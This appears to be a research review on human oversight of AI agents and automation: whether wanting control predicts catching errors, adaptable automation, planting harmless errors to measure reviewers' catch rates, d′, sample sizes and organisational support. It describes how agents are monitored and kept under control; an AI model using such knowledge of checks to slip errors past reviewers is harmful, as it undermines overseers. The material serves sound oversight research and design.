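Some people want more control than others in most parts of their lives. Psychologists measure this with the Desirability of Control Scale, a 20-item questionnaire that covers, for example, whether someone would rather give orders than receive them. In *Individual Preferences In The Use Of Automation*, Thropp (2006) studied desire for control together with anxiety and attentional control, the ability to focus on what matters and to shift attention between tasks. People with better attentional control preferred less automation, but Thropp observed few differences in performance.

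In *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) appear to describe the same experiments in detail, so the two works probably amount to one piece of evidence. They first had 303 students fill in a questionnaire about attention and imagine a computer that was right 90% of the time. The quarter with the lowest attention scores wanted the computer to do 67.5% of the work on average, and the quarter with the highest scores wanted 61.5%, a small difference.

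Of these students, 36 then did a task in which they had to pick out short flashes and tones from slightly longer ones. They could choose among four levels of automation and switch whenever they liked. Students with better attentional control spent more of their time working by hand, but the difference between the groups could easily be chance. These students were no better overall at telling targets from non-targets, as measured by d′.

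Students with better attentional control may have checked the machine more. At the highest level of automation students could choose, the machine answered and the student could agree or veto. Those with better attentional control clicked to agree or veto about 13 times on average, compared with 7 for the others. This difference wasn't significant either, and a click doesn't mean someone caught an error. Thropp and colleagues also suspect the task was too easy to show any benefit of better attention.

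Thropp and colleagues also cite their earlier work, in which people with better attentional control had a stronger desire for control. Even combined with the results above, this doesn't show that people who want control oversee well, because two positive correlations don't imply a third. If desire for control had a correlation of 0.3 with attention, and attention had a correlation of 0.3 with oversight, the correlation between desire for control and oversight could still be anywhere from −0.82 to 1.

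Hass (2019), in *Can I Get a Second Opinion?*, measured desire for control directly. In the main experiment, 244 students looked at 100 photographs of skin. For each one, they chose whether to decide for themselves if it showed cancer or let an automated system decide. Desire for control had almost no relationship with how often they used the system (a correlation of 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.17). In an earlier group of 349 students, those with a stronger desire for control reported slightly more trust in automation (a correlation of 0.24), but the correlation between desire for control and trust was only 0.04 in the main experiment.

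These results suggest that a general desire for control is a poor guide even to how much people will delegate. They don't measure oversight, because the students had to choose before they saw the system's answer and couldn't overrule it afterwards. A questionnaire about a particular agent might be a better predictor than one about giving orders.

Attitudes to automation may be more relevant than a desire for control. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues had students do several tasks like those in a cockpit and asked them afterwards what some of the instruments had shown. In the first experiment, students with more complacent attitudes to everyday automated devices answered 54.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 73.3% for the rest. But Bailey and colleagues didn't find this difference in their second experiment,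 and they didn't report that complacent students detected fewer automation failures in either experiment.

Wanting control can also interfere with overseeing well. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) had 60 people play a surveillance game in which each person flew one aircraft and an AI teammate flew another. The teammate followed fixed rules and had no language model. Players could let it set its own priorities, choose its priorities for it, or send it to a particular spot. Seven players directed it constantly and neglected their own aircraft. They often became overwhelmed or took heavy damage, and some failed a round.

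At the other extreme, some players sent the teammate no commands in four rounds. Bowers and colleagues found no significant effect of the level of control on the team's score, so the seven are a warning about one extreme but don't show that less control is generally better. The score counted targets found and damage avoided, and didn't depend on catching the teammate's mistakes. But a supervisor of a coding agent could make the same mistake as the seven by correcting the wording of every command and never noticing that the agent is working on the wrong project.

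How much control the players wanted also depended on their experience with the teammate. Those who had practised with it let it set its own priorities more often, and six players who hadn't said they were reluctant to do so because they didn't understand how it worked. An employee who asks for approval prompts on the first day may therefore want a chance to get to know the agent.

A few striking cases from a driving-simulator experiment establish little about whether wanting control goes with overseeing well. After a drive in which a deer walked into the road, 21 people said what help they would have wanted from the car. Of the two who wanted none, one was the only driver to hit the deer and the other avoided it safely. Other drivers wanted help with steering or braking that they didn't seem to need. None of the 21 had any automation to supervise, so the experiment compares preferences with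 driving skill rather than skill at overseeing automation.

There is no good evidence either way on whether people who want more control catch more mistakes, because hardly any of these researchers measured how many of the automation's errors each person caught.

### Do people oversee better with a design they prefer?

Even if people who want control aren't better supervisors, each person might still supervise better with a design that suits them. Andre and Wickens warned in 1995 that what users prefer can differ from what helps them perform well, and advised that "user performance should always augment preference ratings".

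People sometimes prefer the design they perform better with. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks, which also saved time on average. All ten blind and low-vision users preferred Peng and colleagues' agent, and they completed more tasks with it.

In other cases, people prefer a level of control that is not the most effective or the easiest. Hass cites research in which drivers preferred collision warnings to automatic control, even where automatic control performed better than they did. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) describes a three-week experiment in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm. Full automation took much less effort, but they were more satisfied on average when they steered the arm themselves. In another experiment the paper describes, people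 who could adjust how much a robot helped them chose settings that performed worse than the best one, even after trying it.

Collier and colleagues' own experiment is a useful test of how far such results apply to oversight. They asked 24 people to use a joystick to guide a robot arm to a can. The arm's direction blended the person's command with the computer's, and the researchers set the computer's share at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. After each setting, participants rated their sense of agency, for example whether the arm had moved as they wanted. Ratings tended to be higher when the arm took longer, less efficient paths (a correlation of 0.52).

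This correlation may reflect the control settings rather than differences between people. It combines 120 results, five from each participant, and the setting influenced both measures. When the computer had full control, it moved the arm in a straight line, so the path was short and the person had little to do. When the person had full control, the path was longer and they had more to do. The correlation could therefore be strong even if, at any one setting, people who felt more in control moved the arm just as efficiently as everyone else.

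A sense of agency also differs from a preference for control. In the second part of the experiment, participants set the computer's share with a dial that started at 50%. If they had cared only about feeling in control, they would have turned it to zero, but their average setting was zero in only about 5% of trials. It was close to 100% in about 20% and close to the starting point in 54%. In two-thirds of trials, they didn't touch the dial after the arm started moving. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting point may have influenced participants and that using the dial may have taken too much effort.

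None of these results measure oversight. The computer always had the can's correct location, so participants had no wrong command to catch. If it had headed for the wrong object, the people who felt more in control might have corrected it sooner, and that would have justified the long paths.

The table compares these results with Zhang and colleagues' experiment on agents that wrote messages, which comes closer to measuring oversight.

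| What people preferred, or felt more in control with | What happened to performance | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Checks during a task (Zhou and colleagues) | Better | Time |
| An agent that pauses to offer choices (Peng and colleagues) | Mostly better, though slower | Completed tasks and choices that matched the user's preferences |
| More manual control of a robot arm (Collier and colleagues) | Worse | Length of the arm's path |
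| An agent that asks only about risky messages (Zhang and colleagues) | No clear difference | Whether people recognised a leak |

People probably judge designs mainly by what they can notice, such as a job taking less time or an agent buying the wrong flavour of water. They don't notice the errors they miss, so a design that lets more errors through can be just as popular, or more popular if it interrupts less. The improved display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested made people more confident about wrong answers they had accepted, without helping them catch more errors. A popular design can also improve results without improving oversight. Chen and colleagues found that planning reduced problems much more than it helped people correct them.

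It may help to question people during the task as well as afterwards. *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ for Concurrent versus Retrospective* reports an experiment in which people's confidence in their accuracy, rated during the task, predicted performance better than their opinions of the system afterwards. Someone comparing two approval prompts could therefore ask reviewers "How sure are you that this action is safe?" at each prompt, then ask at the end which prompt they liked. The ratings can only supplement a count of caught errors, because a reviewer can be sure but wrong.

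### Does choosing your own level help?

Researchers call automation adaptable when the user chooses its level and can change it while working. The argument for it is that users know when they are overloaded, bored or unsure, and can adjust the level to match. The argument against it is that choosing takes attention and people may choose badly.

In practice, people don't adjust the level of automation much. *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) pools five experiments in which 154 people ran a simulated work system with up to six levels. About 95% of them used one level more than half the time. Most switched rarely and made small changes when they did, so the adjustable level worked more like a setting they chose once.

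They also strongly preferred the intermediate levels, whereas Thropp and colleagues' students almost never used the middle one. The results may differ because the studies defined "middle" differently. At Thropp and colleagues' middle level, the student answered first for anything on the left and the machine answered first for anything on the right, so students had to keep two ways of working in mind. People may like sharing a job with a machine but dislike dividing it that way.

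#### An advantage for assigned levels?

Thropp and colleagues concluded that people perform better when they can't choose their level of automation. They tested this in a second experiment with 32 new students from the same pool. They randomly assigned half to level 2, where the student answered first and could change the answer after seeing the machine's. The other half got level 4, where the machine's answer stood unless the student vetoed it within three seconds. They compared the results with those of the 36 students who had chosen their own levels.

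| Who set the level | Number of students | Average d′ |
|---|---|---|
| The students chose | 36 | about 1.65 |
| The researchers assigned level 2 | 16 | 1.77 |
| The researchers assigned level 4 | 16 | 2.27 |

The researchers didn't test the difference between the experiments statistically or randomly assign who got a choice. The figure for students who chose also includes the answers they gave before using the machine's help, while the other two figures include only final answers. That alone could account for the small gap between 1.65 and 1.77. Most of the advantage came from level 4, where a student who did nothing would get the machine's score.

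That score would have been about 2.56, because a machine that is right about 90% of targets and 90% of non-targets has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.28. The students at level 4 averaged 2.27, which suggests that their vetoes did more harm than good. The flashes were probably the main problem, because students who judged them without the machine's help had a d′ of only about 0.5. So the experiment is stronger evidence that these students were bad at overruling a good machine than that having a choice hurt them.

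#### The same schedule, with and without a choice

Bailey and colleagues made a fairer comparison in their second experiment. Students had to keep a moving circle on a target, hold the fuel in two tanks at a set level, and watch four gauges. One group could press a key to automate the circle for 10 seconds whenever they wanted. Each student in the other group was paired with someone in the first and got automation at exactly the same moments, without any say in it. This yoked design separates the effect of choosing the level of automation from the effect of the level itself.

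The gauge task measured how well students oversaw an automated system. The system usually corrected a gauge that had gone wrong and showed a red light, but sometimes it failed, and the student had to notice the problem.

| | Chose when to automate | Same schedule, no choice |
|---|---|---|
| Automation failures detected | 88.8% | 81.7% |
| Error in managing the fuel | 183 | 128 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 73.5 | 60.5 |
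| Instrument readings recalled | 64.4% | 71.1% |

Only the differences in fuel and workload were statistically significant. Students who chose did worse at the fuel task and found the work harder, probably because deciding when to press the key was an extra task. They detected more failures, but with 36 students in the analysis, the true effect of choosing on detection could plausibly range from about 5 percentage points worse to 19 points better. The effect of choice on oversight therefore remains unknown, although general performance alone would suggest that choice was harmful.

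The students had to make this choice again every 10 seconds to keep the automation on, which is much more work than choosing a setting for an AI agent once. They kept the circle under manual control about 93% of the time. Those who used the automation most were also the worst at keeping the circle on target, but that doesn't show that automation made them worse, because students who were already struggling had the most reason to press the key.

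#### Choosing what to see and when to use help

Users can also choose how much a system explains about itself. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, reports that people use automation more accurately when it is more transparent, but that choosing the amount of information themselves makes them no more accurate than a fixed setting does. Accurate use is a closer measure of oversight than a fuel score, because it includes not following the automation when it is wrong. If the same is true of AI agents, a company would do better to find out which details help its reviewers and show those to everyone than to let each reviewer choose how much to see.

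Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, tested whether training leads to better choices. People judged the movements of ships with a machine-learning aid. The researchers first required them to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid. When participants could decide for themselves, they collected less evidence and used the aid less, but still did better than without it.

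That is encouraging for training, but it doesn't show that having a choice helped, because the comparison was with working unaided. People might have done better still if the researchers had kept the requirements. The drop in evidence is a concern for oversight because a reviewer who learned to open the original order before approving a payment may stop once it is optional.

Hass's study of skin photographs gives some evidence for letting people choose which cases to hand over. Students correctly judged 67% of the photographs they kept for themselves, while the automated system was right 60% of the time. They gave the system a little over a third of the photographs, so their combined accuracy was probably about 64%, better than the system alone. Hass thinks the students should have used the system more, because an earlier group scored below 60% on 56 of the 100 photographs. But that group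 got no feedback, while these students saw the correct answer after every photograph and may have learned from it.

An agent's user rarely gets such quick feedback. If nobody discovers a bad payment for three months, the clerk who approved it has no reason to change the setting in the meantime.

### What a direct test with AI agents would need

No one seems to have tested this directly with AI agents yet. Researchers would have to measure how much control people want over an agent, then count how many of its mistakes the same people catch. Bowers and colleagues come fairly close, but the teammate in their study followed fixed rules, and their score didn't measure oversight separately. Anthropic counted the dangerous commands its testers refused, but its published results don't relate those counts to how much control each tester wanted.

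The researchers would need to ask people how much control they want before anyone used the agent, since a bad experience could change the answers. They would then have to assign everyone the same level of automation. If people who wanted control got more prompts, they would also get more chances to catch errors, and the researchers couldn't tell whether they were better at it. The agent's work would have to include sound actions as well as planted errors, so that the researchers could calculate d′, which measures how well each person tells the two apart.

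Researchers could test whether people do better with the design they prefer by having each person use two designs in random order and say which they preferred. They would then compare how well people did with their preferred design and with the other one, allowing for one design being better for everybody. To test whether choosing itself makes a difference, they could use Bailey and colleagues' yoked design, in which half the people choose a level and each of the others gets the level a partner chose.

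#### How many people?

Suppose that the true correlation between wanting control and overseeing well is 0.2, which is weak but could still matter to a large company. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For a correlation *r*, the number of people they need is approximately

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(*r*))² + 3

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The function artanh (the inverse hyperbolic tangent) puts correlations on a scale where chance variation is about the same size whatever the correlation. For *r* = 0.2, artanh(*r*) is 0.203, which gives 194 people. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take 85 people, and detecting one of 0.1 would take 783.

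With 36 people, the chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 is only about 21%. Picking people with very high and very low scores, as Thropp and colleagues did, raises that chance somewhat. Still, a handful of small experiments without a significant result is roughly what you'd expect whether the correlation was 0.2 or zero.

#### Unreliable scores

Both measurements also contain noise. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between people. A good questionnaire might have a reliability of 0.8. A catch rate based on a few planted errors is likely to be far less reliable, because it also depends on which errors the person was given and whether they were interrupted at the wrong moment.

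Noise makes a correlation look weaker than it is. The expected correlation between the scores is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.4 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.3, researchers will see about

0.4 × √(0.8 × 0.3) = 0.196

So the measured correlation is half the true one, and a moderate relationship looks weak. Planting more errors for each person makes the catch rate more reliable. The table assumes that ten planted errors give a reliability of 0.3 and uses a standard formula to estimate the reliability for other numbers of errors.

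| Planted errors per person | Reliability of the catch rate | Correlation the researchers would see | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.07 | about 1,490 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | about 200 |
| 30 | 0.56 | 0.27 | about 110 |

Anthropic's 1,053 testers each saw one dangerous command. That is a good way to estimate the average catch rate but a very poor way to identify the best reviewers, because a tester who refused the command might be excellent or might just have been paying attention at that moment.

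But if researchers plant too many errors, say 30 in a session of 100 actions, people will start to expect them, and the test will no longer resemble supervising an agent that is nearly always right. Researchers could spread the errors over several weeks of normal work, though few participants would stay that long unless it was part of their job.

Even a true correlation of 0.4 would be little help in deciding who should get which setting. If both traits follow a bell curve, someone with an above-average desire for control would have a 63% chance of being above average at oversight, compared with 50% for someone picked at random. A company that gave approval prompts only to the people who wanted them most would still rely on many below-average reviewers and would take the prompts away from many good ones.

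## Testing oversight and revising the setting

How much control people want is a poor predictor of what they will catch, so a company has to test its reviewers with the agent they will supervise. *Looks Fine to Me*, published in October 2026, is a good model for such a test. The researchers gave 36 programmers six short tasks each, and a coding agent wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, and in two it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail. In the other two the code passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told the programmers that the checks covered only basic functions.

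They measured oversight in three ways, with very different results for the 71 silent defects on which they had usable data.

| Measure | What the researchers recorded | Result for silent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived oversight | How confident and how thorough programmers said they were, from 1 to 5 | Confidence of 4 or 5 in 34 of 43 misses (79%) |
| Behavioural oversight | What programmers did to check the code, such as reading it or running their own tests | More than the required check in 65 of 71 cases (92%) |
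| Effective oversight | Whether they found and fixed the defect | 28 of 71 resolved (39%) |

Most programmers checked the code, but often in ways that could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code had to total gym members' charges, and it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 23 of the 71 cases, programmers made only generic checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. In 35 cases, they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of these they didn't recognise what it meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

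Programming skill predicted success. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and they rated their own skill, so these percentages are rough. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. A company choosing someone to supervise a coding agent should probably prefer a good programmer who rarely uses agents to a weak one who uses them every day.

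Confidence was nearly useless as a guide, but feeling more thorough than usual was informative. Sixteen programmers caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught it. They gave these ratings after the task, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough. Comparing ratings between people was much less informative, because those who generally rated themselves highly didn't check more than others.

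### Planting the errors

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, which includes being able to stop them and being aware of the tendency to trust them too much. Companies could use a checklist to show that they comply, but Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that an auditor could tick off a stop button and a training course without learning whether anyone catches errors. Testing people directly would show this, but it takes time and expertise. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by testing where the checklist leaves doubt.

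To find out which mistakes its clerk catches at the approval prompt, the company whose AI agent pays invoices should base its tests on mistakes the agent has made, such as paying an invoice twice, and change the names and amounts. It needs several kinds of mistake, because a test with only one kind mostly measures how hard that kind is to spot. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers caught the ignored refunds in 9 of 12 cases, but only 1 of 12 caught a defect that merged back-to-back gym classes. Their average confidence was above 4 out of 5 for both.

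Planted errors can be easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) describes automated checks on a model that answers questions from a database. The checks stopped at least 70% of each kind of planted error, but only 44% of the wrong answers the model gave by itself. The researchers had planted the kinds of error the checks were designed to look for. These checks were software, but a company could make the same mistake when testing human reviewers, by planting only the errors it had trained them to find.

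The planted errors have to be harmless. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes inserting incorrect actions among an agent's real ones and intercepting the incorrect ones before they take effect. In the clerk's case, the software would cancel a planted payment even if the clerk approved it.

The company also needs to record how often the clerk refuses sound payments. To do that, someone has to establish which of the payments the company didn't plant were sound, since some of them will be the agent's own mistakes.

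Timing affects the result too. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, so the clerk's employer should plant errors at random times and compare how many the clerk catches in the first and last hours of the day. It should also avoid planting one just after the agent has visibly failed. Programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the evidence is weak, but a test run straight after a failure could easily overstate how many errors the reviewer normally catches.

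### Consent and rare errors

Airports have planted errors in live work for years. Their X-ray machines add images of guns, knives and bombs to pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the screener reports them. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years.

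The screeners knew that the airport was monitoring them this way. The company should also tell the clerk about the tests and what it will do with the results, but not when the errors will appear. Knowing about the tests may make the clerk more careful than usual, so the measured catch rate may be higher than the normal one. Secret testing would avoid that problem, but a clerk who discovered it might reasonably stop trusting the employer or start suspecting that every odd invoice is a test.

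Screeners learn immediately when they have caught an added image, and must then check the same bag again without it. The second look matters because a person who has just passed a test may relax and miss a real problem.

Hsu and colleagues want labour protections and safeguards against using such tests to punish people. One reason for these safeguards is fairness. Another is that a small test can help a company choose a setting for its agent but measures individuals too unreliably to be a good basis for discipline. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 planted images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for a rough comparison between people. For decisions that affect an individual, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9, which took an average of 214 and 481 images respectively. If the clerk sees two planted errors a day, reaching 214 would take about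 five months of work.

Planted errors also distort the test by being too common, since people miss a larger share of rare targets than of frequent ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment with simulated baggage in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most such misses to drifting attention, a problem that would be familiar to someone approving many invoices in a day.

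The airport added threats to 2.9% of bags, a far higher share than contain real ones. At a similar rate, a clerk who approves 60 payments a day would see about two planted errors a day, or 20 in two weeks. If the agent makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 payments, planted errors would be about 30 times as common as real ones. The company could halve the planting rate for a month to see whether the catch rate falls. If it does, the clerk probably catches an even smaller share of real errors.

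A distorted test can still be useful. In 1,184 covert tests at the airport, people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners found 79% of these items, a lower share than of the projected images. But screeners who did better with the images also did better in the covert tests. Their odds of success were almost 50% higher for each additional standard deviation in their image score. This is encouraging for using such tests to compare people or designs, but Hsu and colleagues consider it an open question whether tests of complacency predict how an agent's reviewers handle unusual real cases.

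### Reading the score

Suppose the clerk catches 3 of 20 planted errors, or 15%. With only 20 errors in the test, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 36%, so the clerk may be catching almost none of the mistakes or about a third of them.

Suppose an agent is right 99% of the time and each prompt takes one minute. Under the formula for when to ask, the prompt is worthwhile if a mistake would do more than about 4.6 hours of harm, assuming a true catch rate of 36%. If the true rate is 5%, the threshold rises to 33 hours. A mistake that destroys a day's work falls between these thresholds, so the company can't tell from this test whether to keep the prompt.

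Catching 30 of 200 errors would still give a rate of 15%, but the interval would narrow to between 11% and 21%. A company can get a figure for the whole team faster by testing ten clerks with 20 errors each.

The catch rate also has to be read alongside the rate of wrongful refusals. The two reviewers in the table have the same catch rate, and the last column applies their rates to 1,000 actions, 10 of them wrong.

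| Reviewer | Wrong actions refused | Sound actions refused | d′ | Refusals in 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 60% | 10% | 0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.5 | 6 wrong, 99 sound |
| Suspicious | 60% | 40% | 0.25 − (−0.25) ≈ 0.5 | 6 wrong, 396 sound |

As before, d′ (also called sensitivity) measures how well each reviewer tells wrong actions from sound ones. In this model, each action looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong actions look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and d′ is the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations. The reviewer refuses any action that looks more suspicious than some threshold. Lowering the threshold leads to more refusals of both wrong and sound actions, but doesn't change d′.

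If the suspicious reviewer raised the threshold until they refused only 10% of sound actions, they would catch about 22% of the wrong ones, compared with the selective reviewer's 60%.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that poor sensitivity and a badly placed threshold call for different remedies. A reviewer with a low d′ needs better evidence or more knowledge of the job. One who can tell correct work from mistakes but approves too readily may only need to hear how serious a missed mistake would be. In *EduPanel* (2026), for example, experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. Asking them to object more often would have led them to catch more errors but also to object to more correct ratings.

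Very small tests need a correction, because the formula gives an infinite d′ when someone catches every error. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the number planted, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. The same correction applies to wrongful refusals.

### Cheaper signals

Most companies already log how long people take to approve an action and how often they edit or reject it. Hsu and colleagues suggest using these logs to tell whether people actually review actions before approving them. They would classify an agent at a higher level of autonomy than its settings imply if people consistently approve its actions by reflex. But no one has established which patterns prove careful review, and each signal can be misleading.

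| Signal | What it might mean | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Short approval time | The reviewer isn't reading | An expert can check a familiar action in seconds, and a long time may include lunch |
| Few edits | The reviewer accepts whatever the agent proposes | The work may need no changes, and a reviewer who makes many edits may only be polishing the wording |
| Few rejections | The reviewer approves out of habit | The agent may rarely be wrong, and a reviewer who rejects a lot may be indiscriminate |

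*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows how confusing these signals can be. The study covered 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, and compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments, averaging 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last. Yet the typical time between submission and review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The extra hours could be time the code spent waiting in a queue, so a manager who saw only the times couldn't tell whether reviewers had become more careful.

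Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, and approval of code written by people fell over the same period. But the study had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. Developers updated the agents during that period, and better code would deserve more approvals and fewer comments.

Time on task has a similar problem in *Looks Fine to Me*. Programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't, but the longer time includes fixing the defect. Differences between tasks can also outweigh differences in care. The task with the merged gym classes took 8.7 minutes and the one with the refunds took 6.1, although far fewer people caught the defect in the gym task.

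Signals that are easy to collect are most useful for deciding when to run a real test. If the clerk's typical approval time for similar invoices falls from 40 seconds to 10, the clerk may have become quicker or careless, and the company could plant twenty errors to help find out which.

### When to change the setting

A test result applies only to the kind of action tested. A clerk who spots duplicate payments may not notice a misleading email to a supplier, so the company should set the agent's initiative separately for each. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo. Reading a file is at one end. Moving money comes much later, and the last class is creating other agents or giving them access. A company could use these rules for each type of action:

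| What has happened | What to do with that type of action |
|---|---|
| The team catches most planted errors and refuses few sound actions | Keep the prompt. Raise the agent's initiative only if a separate check shows that it is rarely wrong. |
| The team misses most planted errors | Stop relying on the prompt. Block the action if a mistake would be severe. Otherwise let the agent act, with a backup, a delay or an automated reviewer. |
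| The agent has a new model, tool or permission | Go back to a lower level for the actions affected until a new test is complete. |
| The agent has caused an incident | Lower its initiative the same day, then find out whether anyone approved the action. |

A company whose staff miss errors won't fix the problem by adding prompts if people approve them unread. Before removing a prompt, the company can try a better display or a reviewer who knows the job better, and then test again.

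A company needs evidence about the agent as well as the reviewer before giving the agent more initiative. In the earlier example, the tired clerk caught half the wrong payments, and letting the agent pay without asking was best if it was wrong less than once in 181 payments. To be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is that low, the company would have to check about 540 randomly chosen payments against the original orders and find no errors. If it found one error, it would have to check about 860 in total and find no others. The clerk's approvals can't count as checks, because the clerk misses half the errors.

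Lowering an agent's initiative needs much less evidence than raising it, since an unnecessary prompt takes a minute and an unnecessary payment may be impossible to recover. A company can reasonably apply this lower standard after an incident, provided it later reviews the restriction. Otherwise each incident adds prompts that nobody removes, and people have more to click through.

If someone approved the action that caused the incident, restoring the same approval prompt won't solve the problem. The company should add a disguised version of the incident to its planted errors and see whether other reviewers catch it. If they don't, the prompt or the job is probably at fault, and replacing the person who approved the original action would achieve little.

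A new model may make fewer mistakes but harder ones to spot, so an old catch rate may no longer apply. Hsu and colleagues would void a test result if the model or its software changes in a way that could alter the behaviour tested, if the agent gains a more consequential type of action, or if an important safeguard is removed. In their example of a coding agent, the result expires after a month even if nothing changes. That schedule may be too demanding for a small company. Langer and colleagues consider it unresolved how often to test, including after updates and staff changes. A short retest can at least reveal a large drop in the catch rate. With 20 planted errors each time, a fall from 12 catches to 3 is unlikely to be chance, but a fall from 12 to 9 could easily be.

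### What the organisation has to provide

A reviewer can fail a test for reasons beyond their control. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, argue that effective oversight requires users to know what the agent can and can't do, observe what it is doing, control how it works, and intervene in time. Companies often provide ways to intervene, such as a pause button, but neglect the knowledge and visibility people need to use them well.

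Their fieldwork in a biology laboratory shows why checking only the result may not be enough. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group instead of calculating an average for each fly and then combining the averages. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer was close enough to pass the laboratory's automatic test. The researchers discovered the mistake only when they went through the agent's steps, and they could recognise it because they knew how a biologist should do the analysis.

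Going through the steps can take a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. An employee can't be expected to read that much for every answer, and can't redesign the system to produce a clearer record.

For the clerk, the four components are practical things that someone else has to supply:

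- **Knowledge:** training in the job and in the mistakes this agent tends to make.
- **Visibility:** the signed order and the supplier's usual bank details next to each payment.
- **Control:** the authority to hold a payment, limit what the agent may spend or switch it off.
- **Time:** enough minutes to check a payment before the money leaves.

The last item is easy to calculate but often ignored. If a proper check takes three minutes, 60 payments take three hours. A clerk who is given one hour can properly check at most 20, even if company policy requires more. The company could give the clerk more time, or have the clerk check the 20 riskiest payments and find another safeguard for the rest.

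Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance who may halt an agent, withdraw its access or demand that it redo its work. They should also define what counts as an incident and, before buying the agent, secure the right to see the relevant logs. Without these arrangements, the user may take the blame for a failure they had no real chance of preventing.

Their evidence comes mainly from observing one laboratory and doesn't show how much each component would raise a catch rate. *Looks Fine to Me* found a link between programming skill and success, which supports the case for knowledge. The case for visibility is more complicated, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' improved display helped people find errors faster but didn't help them find more. A company should therefore test each change it makes.

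When a clerk misses an error, the company can find out what to change by asking the clerk about it the same day. A clerk who didn't know that a new bank account is a warning sign needs training, while one who never saw the account number needs a different screen. If the clerk noticed the new account but had no authority to hold the payment, the company has to grant that authority, because neither training nor a better screen would have stopped the payment.
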